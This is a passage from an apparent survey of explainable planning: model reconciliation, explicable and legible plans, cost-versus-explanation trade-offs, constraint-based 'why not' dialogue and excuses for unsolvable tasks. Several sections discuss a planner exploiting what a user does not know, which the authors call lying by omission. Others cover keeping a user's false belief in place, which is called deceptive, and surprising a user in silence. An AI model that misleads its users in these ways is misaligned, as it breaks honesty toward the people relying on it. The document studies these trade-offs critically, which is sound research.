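The planner can also ask the user what she believes. A conditional explanation specifies when the planner should ask about a statement and when it should correct one, depending on the answers so far. The dock robot might ask whether the technician thinks the atrium is clear, and explain only if she says yes. This takes an average of 1.4 messages (one with probability 0.6, two with probability 0.4), while telling her about the blockage without asking always takes one.

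If questions and corrections count equally, asking the user about a fact is better than stating it only when a mistaken belief could make the rest of the explanation shorter. If her belief is correct, asking uses one message and achieves no more than telling her would have.

For example, suppose the atrium is open and the robot avoids it because each move along A costs 3.5. The technician would normally need to hear about both costs, but if she wrongly believes a burst pipe has closed the atrium, B already looks best to her. The robot can ask whether she believes this and, if she does, skip the explanation. Asking saves messages on average if she probably does. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that questions like this exploit what the user doesn't know, and that one could call this lying by omission.

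They tested the methods on ten problems from each of three benchmarks, with a simulated user and three uncertain conditions per problem. Asking the user questions first made the explanation shorter than the conformant explanation in 17 of the 30 problems and never made it longer. When the questions were counted too, the exchange was longer in 19 problems and shorter in four. One reason may be that the search favoured strategies that might end early, even if they took longer when the user gave the other answer.

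A third method, anytime search, is meant for when the user is waiting. It makes assumptions about what she believes, adds corrections until the plan is optimal under those assumptions, and then checks the assumptions with her. If she confirms them, the search stops. Otherwise it discards the possibilities her answers rule out and continues. It found its first solution within 30 seconds on every problem, including two Logistics problems on which the conformant search took almost half an hour. But in 20 of the 30 problems, the user faced more questions and corrections than with a conformant explanation, including nine instead of two in one BlocksWorld problem.

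### Several users at once

The same methods work when several users hold different beliefs and the planner knows what each of them believes. The planner treats the beliefs they all share as definite and the others as possible, then looks for a conformant explanation. In one rescue example, a commander outside the building and a teammate inside it expect the robot to take different routes. Three corrections satisfy them both, although one of the three is necessary only for the teammate.

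A merged model can also describe a user who doesn't exist. Suppose one technician knows only about the blockage, another knows only the badge rule, and both already accept route B. The merged model treats each fact as something a user might not know, so $M_{max}$ describes someone who knows neither, and the planner explains the detour even though neither technician needs the explanation.

The planner could instead prepare a separate explanation for each person. This takes longer, and Sreedharan and colleagues warn that inconsistent explanations could confuse a team that relies on a shared understanding of the task.

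### Finding out through dialogue

All of these methods need a list of what the user might believe, but Ho and Tran's method starts without one. Their robot presents its plan, and the user can accept it, point out that she already knew something, say which step won't work and why, or offer a shorter plan. The robot uses her reply to choose its next corrections, trying small sets first.

In one example, block a is on top of block b, and the goal is to have b on top of a. The robot plans to lift a off, put it down, pick up b and stack it on a. The user thinks the robot can just stack b on a. The robot checks her plan against its own model and tells her that it can't stack b without holding it first. She suggests picking up b first. The robot tells her that it can't pick up a block with something on top, and she accepts the original plan.

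The user is still wrong about when the robot can lift one block off another, but the error doesn't change the length of her best plan, so the robot can't detect it. The error becomes apparent in a later problem, when it leads her to suggest a plan that wouldn't work.

Ho and Tran tested the method on 12 problems with six kinds of error in the user's model. Every dialogue ended within seven rounds, and it took only three when the user's model lacked whole actions and the explanation needed 41 corrections. They describe their system as slower than those that know the user's model, but their timings are mixed. It was slower than the 2017 search in 30 of 48 cases and faster in 16. On one Rover problem it took 15 seconds, while the search took 1,513. A shorter plan from the user may directly reveal a correction she needs, which the search would have to find by trial and error.

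However, the user in these tests was another program, which always answered truthfully, shared the robot's vocabulary and computed an optimal plan before replying. A person might only be able to say that the detour looks odd.

### Predicting which explanation will satisfy someone

It is easier for people to say whether a step surprises them. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, train a program on answers of this kind. The program doesn't represent the user's beliefs at all. It predicts whether someone who has received a set of messages $m$ would expect a given step $s_i$. The planner then chooses the messages that minimise

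$$C(m) + \alpha \sum_i \left(1 - \hat{L}(s_i, m)\right).$$

Here $C(m)$ is the cost of communicating the messages, and $\hat{L}$ is 1 if the program predicts that the user would expect the step and 0 if not. The number $\alpha$ determines how much each surprising step counts.

They tried this with a simulated warehouse robot that takes a fragile box to a station for inspection before delivering it. The same station charges batteries, but the robot's battery is full, so the detour looks odd. Forty-five people recruited online watched eight journeys and marked the moves they found inexplicable, while receiving explanatory messages in random order. The researchers excluded seven people who found nothing odd in the first journey. A decision tree trained on the other 38 people's answers scored 0.935 on answers held back from training. That score may be less impressive than it looks, because most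 moves in a delivery surprise nobody and a program that always predicted "expected" might also score well.

The program predicted that people would accept the detour after a single message saying that fragile boxes need inspection at the station. By the formal definition, they would also need to know that this box was fragile. But people can work that out from what the robot does, an inference that the program captured and a formal model would miss.

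This approach assumes that later users believe roughly the same things as the people who supplied the answers. In the study, everyone had read the same instructions and taken a short test on them. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting more varied users into groups and training a predictor for each group. A designer also has to rule out false messages, as with the basic method.

### Judging the level of detail from a question

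The planner can also infer something about a user's beliefs from her question. If the technician asks "why not route A?", she presumably knows about neither the blockage nor the badge rule, since either would have deterred her from that route. Before she asked, the planner gave only a 0.28 probability to her knowing about neither.

In *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) base their method, HELM, on this kind of inference. They assume that the user's model is correct but less detailed than the planner's. It leaves out some fluents, such as the battery level, and the conditions that mention them. Such a model allows every plan the full model allows, and usually more. The user therefore never doubts that the planner's plan would work, and the planner only has to show why the user's alternative wouldn't.

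In their example, a Mars rover goes back to its lander to recharge before sampling a rock, and an operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The planner proceeds in three steps:

1. It discards every version of the operator's model in which her alternative fails, since she wouldn't have suggested it.
2. It takes the least detailed versions that remain.
3. It looks for the cheapest set of fluents that would make her alternative fail in those versions.

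The third step gives a single fluent, whether the battery is above 75%, which is a condition for sampling rock. The rover doesn't have to mention its other battery thresholds or its storage. The explanation still holds if the operator knows more than the planner assumed, because whatever rules out a plan in a less detailed model also rules it out in a more detailed one.

If the user suggests several alternatives, each fluent rules out some of them, and a group of fluents rules out only what its members rule out individually. Choosing the lowest-cost group is then a set-cover problem. This is NP-complete, but a simple greedy method finds a group whose cost is at most the minimum times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives one fluent can rule out. On benchmark Rover problems with four alternatives, the greedy method took 49 seconds on average, compared with 204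 for an exhaustive search. Its explanations contained about 11.4 statements, compared with 10.9 for the exhaustive search, while explaining everything the user might not know would have taken about 193.

The researchers also demonstrated the idea with a Fetch robot that puts away groceries. One user asks why the robot doesn't put the sugar jar on the high shelf itself and learns that it can't reach. Another suggests gripping the jar near its base and learns that the arm would hit the table.

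HELM suits users who lack detail better than users who are wrong. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues say that the planner can still rule out a mistaken user's alternative in the same way, but must also justify its own plan. They suggest letting the user ask about any step she thinks won't work. An alternative that works but costs more also needs a different answer, since the three steps only identify reasons a plan would fail.

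### When the user and the planner have no words in common

A user can understand battery levels and badges once someone mentions them. But a program that has learned to play a video game may represent each situation as pixels or the contents of memory, and corrections in those terms would be useless to her.

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, have people supply the vocabulary instead. They train a classifier to recognise each concept, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", in the program's representation of the game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player might ask why the character jumps over a skull instead of walking left. The system lists the concepts that are absent where walking left fails. It then samples nearby situations where walking left works and crosses off any concept missing from one of them, since a true precondition would be present every time.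 The remaining concept is "no skull on the left". If no concept remains, the system reports that the vocabulary is incomplete.

When an alternative works but costs more, the system looks for concepts that make an action expensive. In one example, attacking the skull costs at least 500, while the program's whole plan costs 20.

The method can mistake a coincidence for a rule. If a delivery robot has only ever entered the atrium with the lights on, the method will keep "lights on" as a possible rule alongside "has a badge". The system therefore estimates how likely each answer is to be right, allowing for classifier errors and for how common the concept is. In one game scene, it gave the correct answer a probability of only about 0.51 because the concept was present in most situations.

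Sreedharan and colleagues also had students play a box-pushing puzzle in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing. Students who saw the missing precondition in words whenever they broke the rule finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who saw a picture with the important regions highlighted. The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because the words state the rule, while players who see a highlighted switch still have to guess it.

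### Using a language model to infer what the user believes

A language model can do some of this translation without a classifier for each concept, because it can often tell that "greenish cup" and "green_mug" mean the same thing. Besch and colleagues use one in this way for their wheelchair-mounted robot arm. To infer a user's belief from her question, the language model picks out the action and the object, then searches the robot's records in a fixed order:

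1. the types of object it knows;
2. the actions it can perform now;
3. the objects it has located;
4. the actions blocked by an unmet precondition.

If a user asks why the robot can't cut an apple it has located, and the records list cutting as neither available nor blocked, the system replies that the robot hasn't been trained to do it.

Besides the 24 episodes about explanations, the team tested 16 in which the system had to suggest how to move the wheelchair so that the robot could see a missing object. About 78% of the suggestions were right. One author and the same language model graded all the answers. Their grades agreed closely (0.91, where 1 is full agreement), but neither grader was independent. The researchers also questioned the real robot themselves, and they name a user study as a next step.

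Many of the errors about preconditions came from unusual names. The robot's records list a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. Giving the model a short dictionary of such terms raised its accuracy from about 79% to 92%. Adjectives also misled the model. In an early trial, it concluded that the robot had located a "greenish mug" because the robot's records included a green apple.

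The language model was small enough to run on a workstation beside the robot, and a larger one would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But users with different beliefs can also ask the same question. One user who asks why the arm can't pour from the thermos may not know that it has to grasp the thermos first. Another may know this and see the thermos in the gripper, where the robot has failed to detect it. The system tells both users that the robot isn't holding the thermos, which helps the first user but is false in the second case.

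## Choosing a plan closer to what the user expects

A planner can sometimes avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the user expects, which researchers call explicable planning. If the dock robot goes through the atrium, the technician has nothing to ask about. The planner keeps its own model and looks for a plan that works in that model and is optimal, or nearly optimal, in the user's.

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, choose the plan $\pi$ that minimises

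$$C(\pi, M^R) + \lambda \cdot \text{dist}(\pi, \pi_h),$$

where $\pi_h$ is the plan the user expects and $\lambda$ sets how much a departure from it counts. Their example is a robot that someone has asked to darken a room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the light bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may cost it least, and only the distance term steers it towards the blinds.

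*Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) uses a stricter rule. The planner finds the plans closest to what the user expects and picks the one with the lowest cost. It therefore rejects any plan that is even slightly further from the user's expectations, however much lower its cost.

If the robot plans in the user's model, the result is a plan she expects, but it may be impossible for the robot to carry out or have far too high a cost, as Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) point out in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*.

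### Measuring the distance from the expected plan

The simplest distance is the extra cost of a plan in the user's model. For route B in the dock example, this is 2. Kulkarni and colleagues use three other measures. Action distance compares the sets of actions in two plans:

$$1 - \frac{|A(\pi) \cap A(\pi_h)|}{|A(\pi) \cup A(\pi_h)|}.$$

Causal link distance applies the same formula to the links between actions, where one action produces something a later one needs. State sequence distance compares the two plans state by state and counts each extra step in the longer plan as a complete mismatch.

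Action distance ignores the order of actions, even when order matters. Suppose a driver expects a car to signal and then change lanes. If the car changes lanes and then signals, the action distance is 0 because both plans contain the same actions. State sequence distance is greater than 0, because the signal is off during the lane change in one plan and on in the other. Action distance also cannot exceed 1. Routes A and B share no moves, so their distance is 1, but a tour of the whole building that shared no moves with A would also be at distance 1 from it.

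Kulkarni and colleagues therefore used people's judgements to learn how to combine the three distances. They showed 20 licensed drivers simulated manoeuvres by a self-driving car and asked them to mark each action as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions that the drivers marked explicable. A statistical model that predicted these scores from the three distances accounted for about 90% of their variation.

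Searching for a high score is difficult because adding an action to a plan can raise or lower its score. For example, a car that turns left and then parks is behaving as expected, but switching on its left indicator after it has stopped would lower the score. The planner therefore keeps generating plans up to a cost limit, looking for better scores, rather than stopping at the first plan it finds.

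In all 13 test problems, people gave these plans higher scores than the lowest-cost plans. In six of the problems, the explicable plan cost no more than the optimal one, but a planner that minimizes only cost would not favor the expected plan over others that tie with it.

### Learning expectations without a model of the user

To compute these distances, someone has to write down the user's model. Kulkarni and colleagues asked their drivers eight questions about how the car should behave and built the model from the majority answers. All 20 drivers wanted the car to signal before changing lanes. They split 11 to 9 on two questions, which the researchers left out.

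Zhang and colleagues' planner doesn't need the user's model. They assume that people understand a plan by seeing each action as part of some task, such as collecting or storing a sample. People label the actions in example plans with these tasks, and an action they can't assign to any task counts as inexplicable. For example, if a rover drives towards a storage area and then straight back, the second move gets no label. A program trained on these labels predicts the labels for new plans, and the planner prefers plans in which most actions have one.

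Researchers tested explicable plans, which are closer to what the user expects, with a robot building towers of blocks. Some blocks were heavy and had a higher cost to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. The robot's lowest-cost plan might leave a heavy block where it was and build on top of it, which took more moves and looked roundabout. Thirteen people watched recordings and rated each plan's comprehensibility out of 10. The explicable plans averaged 9.65 and the lowest-cost plans 6.92. The researchers had picked test problems where the lowest-cost plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would be smaller across ordinary tasks.

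In a separate rover simulation, the planner favoured plans whose next task was easy to predict, which also made the plans more explicable. Across six trials, average plan length rose by 0.4% to 12%.

In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) object that a person can say what an action is for without having expected it. The technician could label the robot's move into the canteen "going to the lab" and still find it strange. They also doubt that expectations learned from a crowd reveal much about one person. People mostly agree that a moving robot should take a short path, but may disagree widely about how it should carry out a task with many steps.

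### Trading extra cost against corrections

In the dock example, the robot can do what the technician expects in only one of the four cases.

| Difference between the models | Can the robot conform without explaining? | Extra cost | Corrections needed to explain route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The atrium is blocked | No | – | 1 |
| Entering the atrium requires a badge | No, since it has no badge | – | 1 |
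| The move into the atrium costs 6 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| The robot must also visit the mail room | No, since A misses it | – | 1 |

When both options exist, the planner has to choose. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning* (2019), have it choose a plan and a set of true corrections together, so as to minimise

$$|E| + \alpha \left( C(\pi, M^R) - C^*_{M^R} \right).$$

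The plan must work in the planner's model and be optimal in the user's corrected model, $M_E$. It does not have to be optimal in the planner's model, as the plan in an ordinary explanation does. The constant $\alpha$ sets how many corrections are worth making to save one unit of cost.

In the third row of the table, A costs 8 in the planner's model and B costs 6. If the robot conforms, it makes no corrections but incurs an extra cost of 2, for a total of $2\alpha$. If it explains, it incurs no extra cost but makes two corrections, removing "cost-2" from the technician's model and adding "cost-6", for a total of 2. Explaining is better when $\alpha$ is above 1, conforming is better when it is below 1, and they tie at 1. If a designer counted a change of cost as one correction instead of two, the threshold would fall to 0.5, so a value of $\alpha$ can be interpreted only if we know how corrections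 are counted.

With $\alpha = 0$, the planner minimises corrections however much the plan costs. With a large enough $\alpha$, it chooses an optimal plan that needs as few corrections as possible. The resulting explanation can be shorter than one found by choosing an optimal plan first and then explaining it. For example, if two routes tie for lowest cost, but the first takes one correction to explain and the second takes three, a planner that considers cost and explanation together will pick the first.

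A robot can also combine the two approaches, explaining some differences and changing its plan to avoid having to explain others. In the researchers' search-and-rescue demonstration, rubble has blocked the route the commander expects. The robot's best route uses a newly opened passage, and explaining it requires three corrections to her model. The robot could instead clear some other rubble and follow a route that requires only one correction, though this raises the plan's cost. Even the plan closest to her expectations requires a correction, so a planner that could only conform to her expectations, and not explain, would have no fully satisfactory plan.

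### How well the trade-off works

The program for this, MEGA, searches through versions of the user's model, fewest corrections first, like the 2017 search. For each version, it finds the optimal plans, checks whether the robot can carry them out, and records the best total so far. It stops at the first version with a plan that is also optimal for the robot. That plan has no extra cost, and every remaining version needs at least as many corrections, so none can have a lower total. The stopping point doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so a designer can run the search once and then try different values.

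Chakraborti and colleagues tested a faster version that checks only one optimal plan in each model, and so can miss good compromises. In one scenario, an upgraded Mars rover can now carry soil and rock samples together, but a Martian who has spied on it still expects its old, cautious routine. The rover needs one action to photograph something from where it stands. The Martian expects six: sample the soil, send the data, empty the store, sample a rock, send that data and take the photograph. Justifying the single action takes six corrections. By the time $\alpha$ reached 1, the program was giving the full explanation. At lower values, it performed some of the unnecessary steps instead.

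The search was slow when the models differed a lot. On six problems from this scenario and one about a robot bartender, it took at most 45 seconds with two differences, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes with ten. But the user doesn't have to wait after asking for an explanation, because the planner has prepared it along with the plan.

The researchers also compared three kinds of plan on search-and-rescue maps.

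| Kind of plan | Average corrections | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Fully expected | 0 | 16 |

With these averages in the objective, the best choice is full conformity when $\alpha$ is below about 0.13, the compromise between 0.13 and 0.5, and the robot's own best plan above 0.5. The thresholds are rough because the averages come from different sets of maps. But removing the last correction added 7.5 to the plan's cost, far more than the 3 added by going from 2.5 corrections to one. People in the accompanying study still asked for an explanation almost a third of the time when the plan was fully what they expected.

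The planner can also surprise the user and say nothing. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues allow for this by adding a penalty for whatever surprise remains after the corrections. Suppose this penalty is $\gamma$ for each unit by which the plan's cost seems too high to the user. In the dock example, the total penalty is then $2\alpha$ for conforming, 2 for explaining, and $2\gamma$ for taking B in silence. If $\gamma$ is smaller than both $\alpha$ and 1, the robot should take B in silence. This might suit a technician who pays little attention when the robot arrives.

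### Plans that contain their own explanations

In all of these approaches, the explanation is separate from the plan. In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) make the explanation part of the plan by treating each correction as an action. They call the result a self-explaining plan.

To find one, the planner keeps track of two things at once: the state of the world and what the user believes about it. Suppose the atrium is blocked, as the technician knows, but she also thinks the canteen is closed. In simplified form, two of the robot's actions might look like this:

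```
(:action move-dock-canteen
  :precondition (and (at-dock) (canteen-open)
                     (believed-at-dock) (believed-canteen-open))
  :effect (and (at-canteen) (not (at-dock))
               (believed-at-canteen) (not (believed-at-dock))))

(:action say-canteen-open
  :precondition (canteen-open)
  :effect (believed-canteen-open))
```

The robot can enter the canteen only if entry is possible and the technician believes it is, so the plan has to begin with the message. For a disputed rule, such as the need for a badge, the planner uses a switch much like the "badge-rule" fluent described earlier, and a message turns it on.

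An ordinary planner that can handle such conditions can then choose messages as well as actions. A designer sets the cost of each message, and the planner weighs it against the cost of a plan that needs no message. Messages can also have preconditions. If the robot has no radio signal in the basement, it has to send its message before going down.

Finding a plan that works in both models is PSPACE-complete, the same class as ordinary planning. Such a plan is guaranteed only to seem possible to the user. To make sure that she also thinks it is the best, the planner must also check that it is optimal in her corrected model. *Planning with mental models* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2024) uses self-explaining plans to handle the trade-off with $\alpha$ without searching through versions of the user's model.

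Users can learn some things just by watching the robot act. If a commander who thinks a door is locked will see the robot open it, the planner can add "believed-unlocked" to the effects of opening the door and leave out the message saying that it is unlocked. People do the same when they demonstrate a skill instead of describing it first.

This works only if she is watching, so a commander who has to approve the plan beforehand still needs the message. The planner also has to predict what she will infer, which gets harder as the inference gets longer. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the planner knows everything she believes and that she believes each fluent to be either true or false.

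### Explicable, legible and predictable plans

An expected plan is not always one that tells an observer what the robot is doing. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish three properties:

- An explicable plan is close to what the user expects, given a goal she knows.
- A legible plan helps her work out which goal the robot is pursuing.
- A predictable plan helps her work out what the robot will do next, given a goal she knows.

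Suppose the technician doesn't know whether the robot is heading for the lab or the mail room. The shortest way to the lab is through the atrium, and the shortest way to the mail room is through the canteen. If the robot is going to the lab, entering the atrium reveals its goal on the first move. If it enters the canteen instead, she will probably guess the mail room, so route B is not legible.

Now suppose she knows the robot is going to the lab. Once it has entered the canteen, the shortest way to the lab is through the mail room, so she can predict the rest of route B even though she didn't expect the robot to take that route. A plan can also be explicable but hard to predict. If there were a second atrium with an equally short route through it, she would accept either route but couldn't predict which one the robot would take.

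*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) uses probabilities to distinguish legible behaviour from predictable behaviour. If $\hat\tau$ is what the robot has done so far, legible behaviour makes $P(g \mid \hat\tau)$ high, where $g$ is the robot's real goal. Predictable behaviour makes $P(\tau' \mid \hat\tau, M^R_h)$ high, where $\tau'$ is what the robot does next.

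These properties matter most while the robot is moving, since its goal is usually obvious once it has arrived. A robot may have to take a detour to be legible, which a designer could avoid by having it announce "I'm going to the lab". The terms also vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues compare their "predictability" to what earlier work on robot motion calls legibility.

### Leaving the user with a false belief

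The main objection to conforming is that it leaves the user's mistake in place and may strengthen it. Each time the robot goes through the atrium, the technician sees what she expected and has no reason to doubt that every move costs 2. If she plans a day of deliveries on that assumption, the robot's battery may run out before the deliveries are finished. Kulkarni and colleagues mention reinforcing a wrong expectation as an extreme case of explicable behaviour and call it deceptive.

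A compromise can also mislead the user. The rescue robot's single correction is true, but it leaves the commander wrongly believing that clearing the rubble is the best plan. The robot knows of a better route, but telling her about it would take two more corrections. This can happen because the trade-off doesn't require the plan to be optimal in the robot's own model.

The extra cost of conforming also recurs on every trip. Over $n$ trips, it comes to $2n\alpha$ for the dock robot, while two corrections still cost 2 in total if the technician remembers them. Explaining is then better whenever $\alpha$ is above $1/n$. For ten trips the threshold is 0.1, compared with 1 for a single trip, so a planner that considers each trip separately will explain too rarely.

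In some places, changing the surroundings is better than either. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a restaurant where customers expect a robot waiter to pass between two tables, which it can't do. Barriers would show customers that the way is closed. The researchers assumed that the detour would surprise customers less each time they saw it, so that ten detours counted about 6.5 times as much as one. Their program, choosing among six possible barriers, recommended none when the robot would serve a customer once and two when it might serve each customer up to ten times.

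Conforming to the user's expectations still makes sense when explanations are hard or impossible to give. A commander running a rescue may be too busy to follow a list of corrections, and a robot in a collapsed building may have no way to send one. Conforming can also give the user time to adjust. Chakraborti and colleagues imagine a robot that has just received a software update and can perform complex new manoeuvres. It could keep to its old behaviour for most tasks and introduce the new abilities gradually, so as not to alarm the person working beside it. That person's false belief about the robot is then temporary, provided the robot eventually corrects it.

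The user's expectation may also be better than the planner's model. In another test by Kulkarni and colleagues, a robot had to deliver a drink and an electronic device. Its lowest-cost plan was to carry them on one tray, where the drink might spill onto the device. People preferred separate trips, although that plan had a higher cost. The risk of a spill is real, though the researchers treated this as a case of conforming to expectations. If the robot's model leaves that risk out of the cost of carrying both together, the model is wrong. A distance term then compensates for the error only on tasks where the user's expectations happen to account for it.

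## When the planner's model is the one that needs changing

When the planner's model is wrong, someone has to correct it, because neither explaining the plan nor choosing a plan the user expects will fix the error.

Correcting the user can fix one false belief but introduce another. Suppose the dock robot has detected that the atrium is blocked, while the technician has heard that cleaners have closed the canteen. The planner sends the robot by route B because it has no information about the canteen closure. The technician expects route A because she doesn't know the atrium is blocked. Model reconciliation treats the planner's model as correct wherever the two models differ. To make B the best route in the technician's model, the planner has to tell her that the atrium is blocked, which is true, and that the canteen is open, which is false. It would be better for the planner and the technician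 to correct each other.

### Who is likely to be right

Whoever checked most recently is usually the best authority on a fact that can change, such as whether a door is open. The planner's designers normally know more than a user about what the robot can do, so the Fetch user shouldn't be able to overrule the requirement to tuck the arm. The robot's records can resolve a disagreement about a cost that measures battery use, but not about one that expresses a preference.

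Whoever sets a task decides its goals, and that may not be the person looking at the plan. If the mail room's staff asked the robot to stop there, it should still go even if the detour surprises the technician. Smith describes a much larger version of this problem at NASA. During the first year of the Mars Exploration Rover mission, a roomful of scientists and engineers met every Martian night to decide what a rover should do the next day. They wanted it to go to different places and take different measurements, so there was no single set of preferences to copy into a planner. Together, their requests also exceeded the rover's time, energy and data storage.

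The scientists used the planning software of the time only after they had settled their goals. Smith wanted them to use a planner much earlier, to help them find out what they wanted. He expected direct questions about their preferences to be annoying and slow, and thought it would work better to show them several quite different plans and let them object. For example, they might ask to keep three activities but do one of them before 4 pm, and the planner would revise the plan.

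On this view, explaining a plan and improving it are parts of the same conversation. A user who asks why the rover didn't use a different instrument may learn something from the answer or may point out a better plan. Smith suggested answering such questions by rerunning the planner with the user's alternative as a constraint, then comparing the two plans.

### Turning "why not?" into a constraint

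Krarup and colleagues turned this suggestion into a working method with four steps:

1. The user asks why the plan does one thing rather than another.
2. The system turns her alternative into a constraint, $\phi$.
3. It adds the constraint to the planner's model, $\Pi$, to get a hypothetical model, $\Pi \times \phi$.
4. The planner solves the hypothetical model, and the user compares the new plan with the old one.

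She can then ask about the new plan, add more constraints or go back to an earlier version. Every plan for $\Pi \times \phi$ must also be a plan for $\Pi$, so a constraint can only rule out plans.

Their main example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Jerry and Tom. Pallet 1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Only one robot can be at a shelf at a time. A robot that isn't carrying anything has to prepare a shelf before the shelf can hold a pallet. In the planner's original plan, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry moves both pallets. The user notices that Tom is standing next to pallet 2 early on and asks why Tom doesn't load it.

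The system creates a new fluent, "Tom has loaded pallet 2", which only that action can make true, and adds it to the goal. An ordinary planner can then solve the new task without modification.

| | Original plan | Plan in which Tom loads pallet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | Sets up shelves 6 and 1, then moves out of the way | Sets up shelves 6 and 1, returns to 6 and takes pallet 2 to 1 |
| Jerry | Takes pallet 1 to shelf 6, then pallet 2 to shelf 1 | Waits at shelf 5, then takes pallet 1 to shelf 6 |
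| Finishing time | 20.003 | 23.502 |

The user's idea makes the plan about 3.5 time units longer. She can work out why by comparing the two plans. Tom can't set up shelf 1 while carrying a pallet, so Tom has to go there and back first, and Jerry can't reach shelf 6 until Tom has left it. The method shows her the consequences of her suggestion, but she has to find the rule behind them herself. Model reconciliation would aim to give her the rule.

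Krarup and colleagues note that planners often return a plan that works rather than the best one, so a slower plan under the user's constraint doesn't prove that the constraint requires a slower plan. If the constraint leads to a faster plan, the user has found an improvement that the planner missed.

A planner can also satisfy a constraint in a way nobody would want. If the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the new plan has him set it up but never use it, and finishes at 23.004. Krarup and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter version, in which the action the user suggests must contribute to a goal. The system marks the facts that the action makes true, then the facts produced by later actions that rely on them, and requires one of the marked facts to be a goal. The resulting plan finishes at 29.003. Setting up shelf 4 is now necessary for the delivery, but only because Tom makes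 a pointless stop to put pallet 1 down there and pick it up again before carrying it on to shelf 6.

The constraints come in seven forms, such as requiring an action, forbidding one or changing the order of two. Krarup and colleagues chose these forms to match the questions people asked in the study described earlier, and they cover 151 of the 168 questions. The form people needed most often forbids an action that the plan contains. The second most common, needed for 35 questions, replaces one action with another at a certain moment. The 17 questions the forms don't cover included complaints about the animation used to show the plans. The method can therefore respond to most of what people ask, but these figures don't measure whether the responses satisfy them.

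Unlike model reconciliation, this method needs no estimate of the user's beliefs. But the planner can't tell whether the user accepted the latest plan, went back to the original, settled on one in between or rejected them all. It also learns nothing for next time, because a constraint applies only to the current task. If the technician tells the robot to avoid the canteen today, it may go through the canteen tomorrow.

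The method also requires more agreement about facts than it first appears to. The user and the planner must have the same names for actions, objects and fluents, or the system can't write down the user's constraint. Their models may otherwise differ, but every hypothetical plan still has to work in the planner's model. The user can therefore add a rule that the planner's model lacks, such as one forbidding the robot to enter the atrium without a badge, but she can't remove a rule or an obstacle that the model includes by mistake. If someone has cleared the atrium and she asks why the robot doesn't go that way, the planner will search for a route through the atrium, which its model still lists as blocked, and find none.

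### Excuses for having no plan

If the robot knows that the atrium is blocked and the technician forbids it to use the canteen, no plan is left. In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) looked for something more useful to tell the user than that the planner had failed. They had been working on a household robot whose vision system sometimes missed an object on a table. If the task required that object, the planner found no plan and the user did not know why.

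They define an excuse as a small change to the starting state that would make a plan possible. If $M$ is the planner's model and $M_X$ is the same model after a set of changes $X$, then $X$ is an excuse when

$$C^*_M = \infty \quad \text{but} \quad C^*_{M_X} < \infty.$$

For the dock robot, "if the atrium were clear" is an excuse but "if I were already in the lab" isn't, because an excuse may not change a fact that could itself make the goal true. It may add objects the planner doesn't know about, such as a spare key. Göbelbecker and colleagues don't let excuses change the actions, because there are far more ways to change the actions than the starting state. They admit that a missing action is sometimes the real problem.

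Most unsolvable tasks have many possible excuses, and some are better than others. In one of their examples, a robot in room 0 has to reach room 1. Locked doors lead from room 0 to rooms 1 and 2. The key to room 1 is in room 2, and the key to room 2 is in room 1. The excuse "if both keys were here" changes more than necessary, since either key would do. A good excuse should also change something the robot can't bring about itself. "If the door to room 1 were unlocked" is a small enough change but an unsatisfying excuse, because the robot could unlock that door if it had the key.

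This search for a deeper cause can be circular. If the door to room 2 were unlocked, the robot could get the key to room 1 from there, then enter room 1 and get the key to room 2. If it already had the key to room 2, it could unlock that door, so each change explains the other. Göbelbecker and colleagues count both as good excuses and let the planner choose the one with the lower cost.

One way to find excuses is to give the planner extra actions that change the starting state, such as one that sets a door to "unlocked". The planner may use these only before its first ordinary action, and their cost is high enough that it uses as few as it can. The extra actions at the start of the plan are the excuse.

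They tested this on benchmark tasks made unsolvable by deleting facts or objects. In Logistics, a fast planner that doesn't guarantee the lowest cost found every excuse in under five seconds, though some were longer than necessary. For one task, it took about a second to find an excuse with a cost of 5.5, while a planner that does guarantee the lowest cost took almost 20 minutes to find one with a cost of 3.5. On the two largest tasks about storing crates, neither planner found an excuse within half an hour.

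An excuse, like a correction in model reconciliation, is a small set of changes to a model. The planner takes a correction to be true and tries to get the user to accept it, but it takes an excuse to be false. For example, a robot that offers the excuse "if the kitchen door were unlocked" believes that the door is locked, and there is no second model for the excuse to repair.

The user can respond by unlocking the door, which changes the world, or by telling the robot that the door is already unlocked, which changes the planner's model. The excuse doesn't indicate which response is right. If the robot's excuse is "if there were a cup on the table", the most likely explanation may be that there is a cup and the robot's camera missed it. A user who knows this can correct the planner's model.

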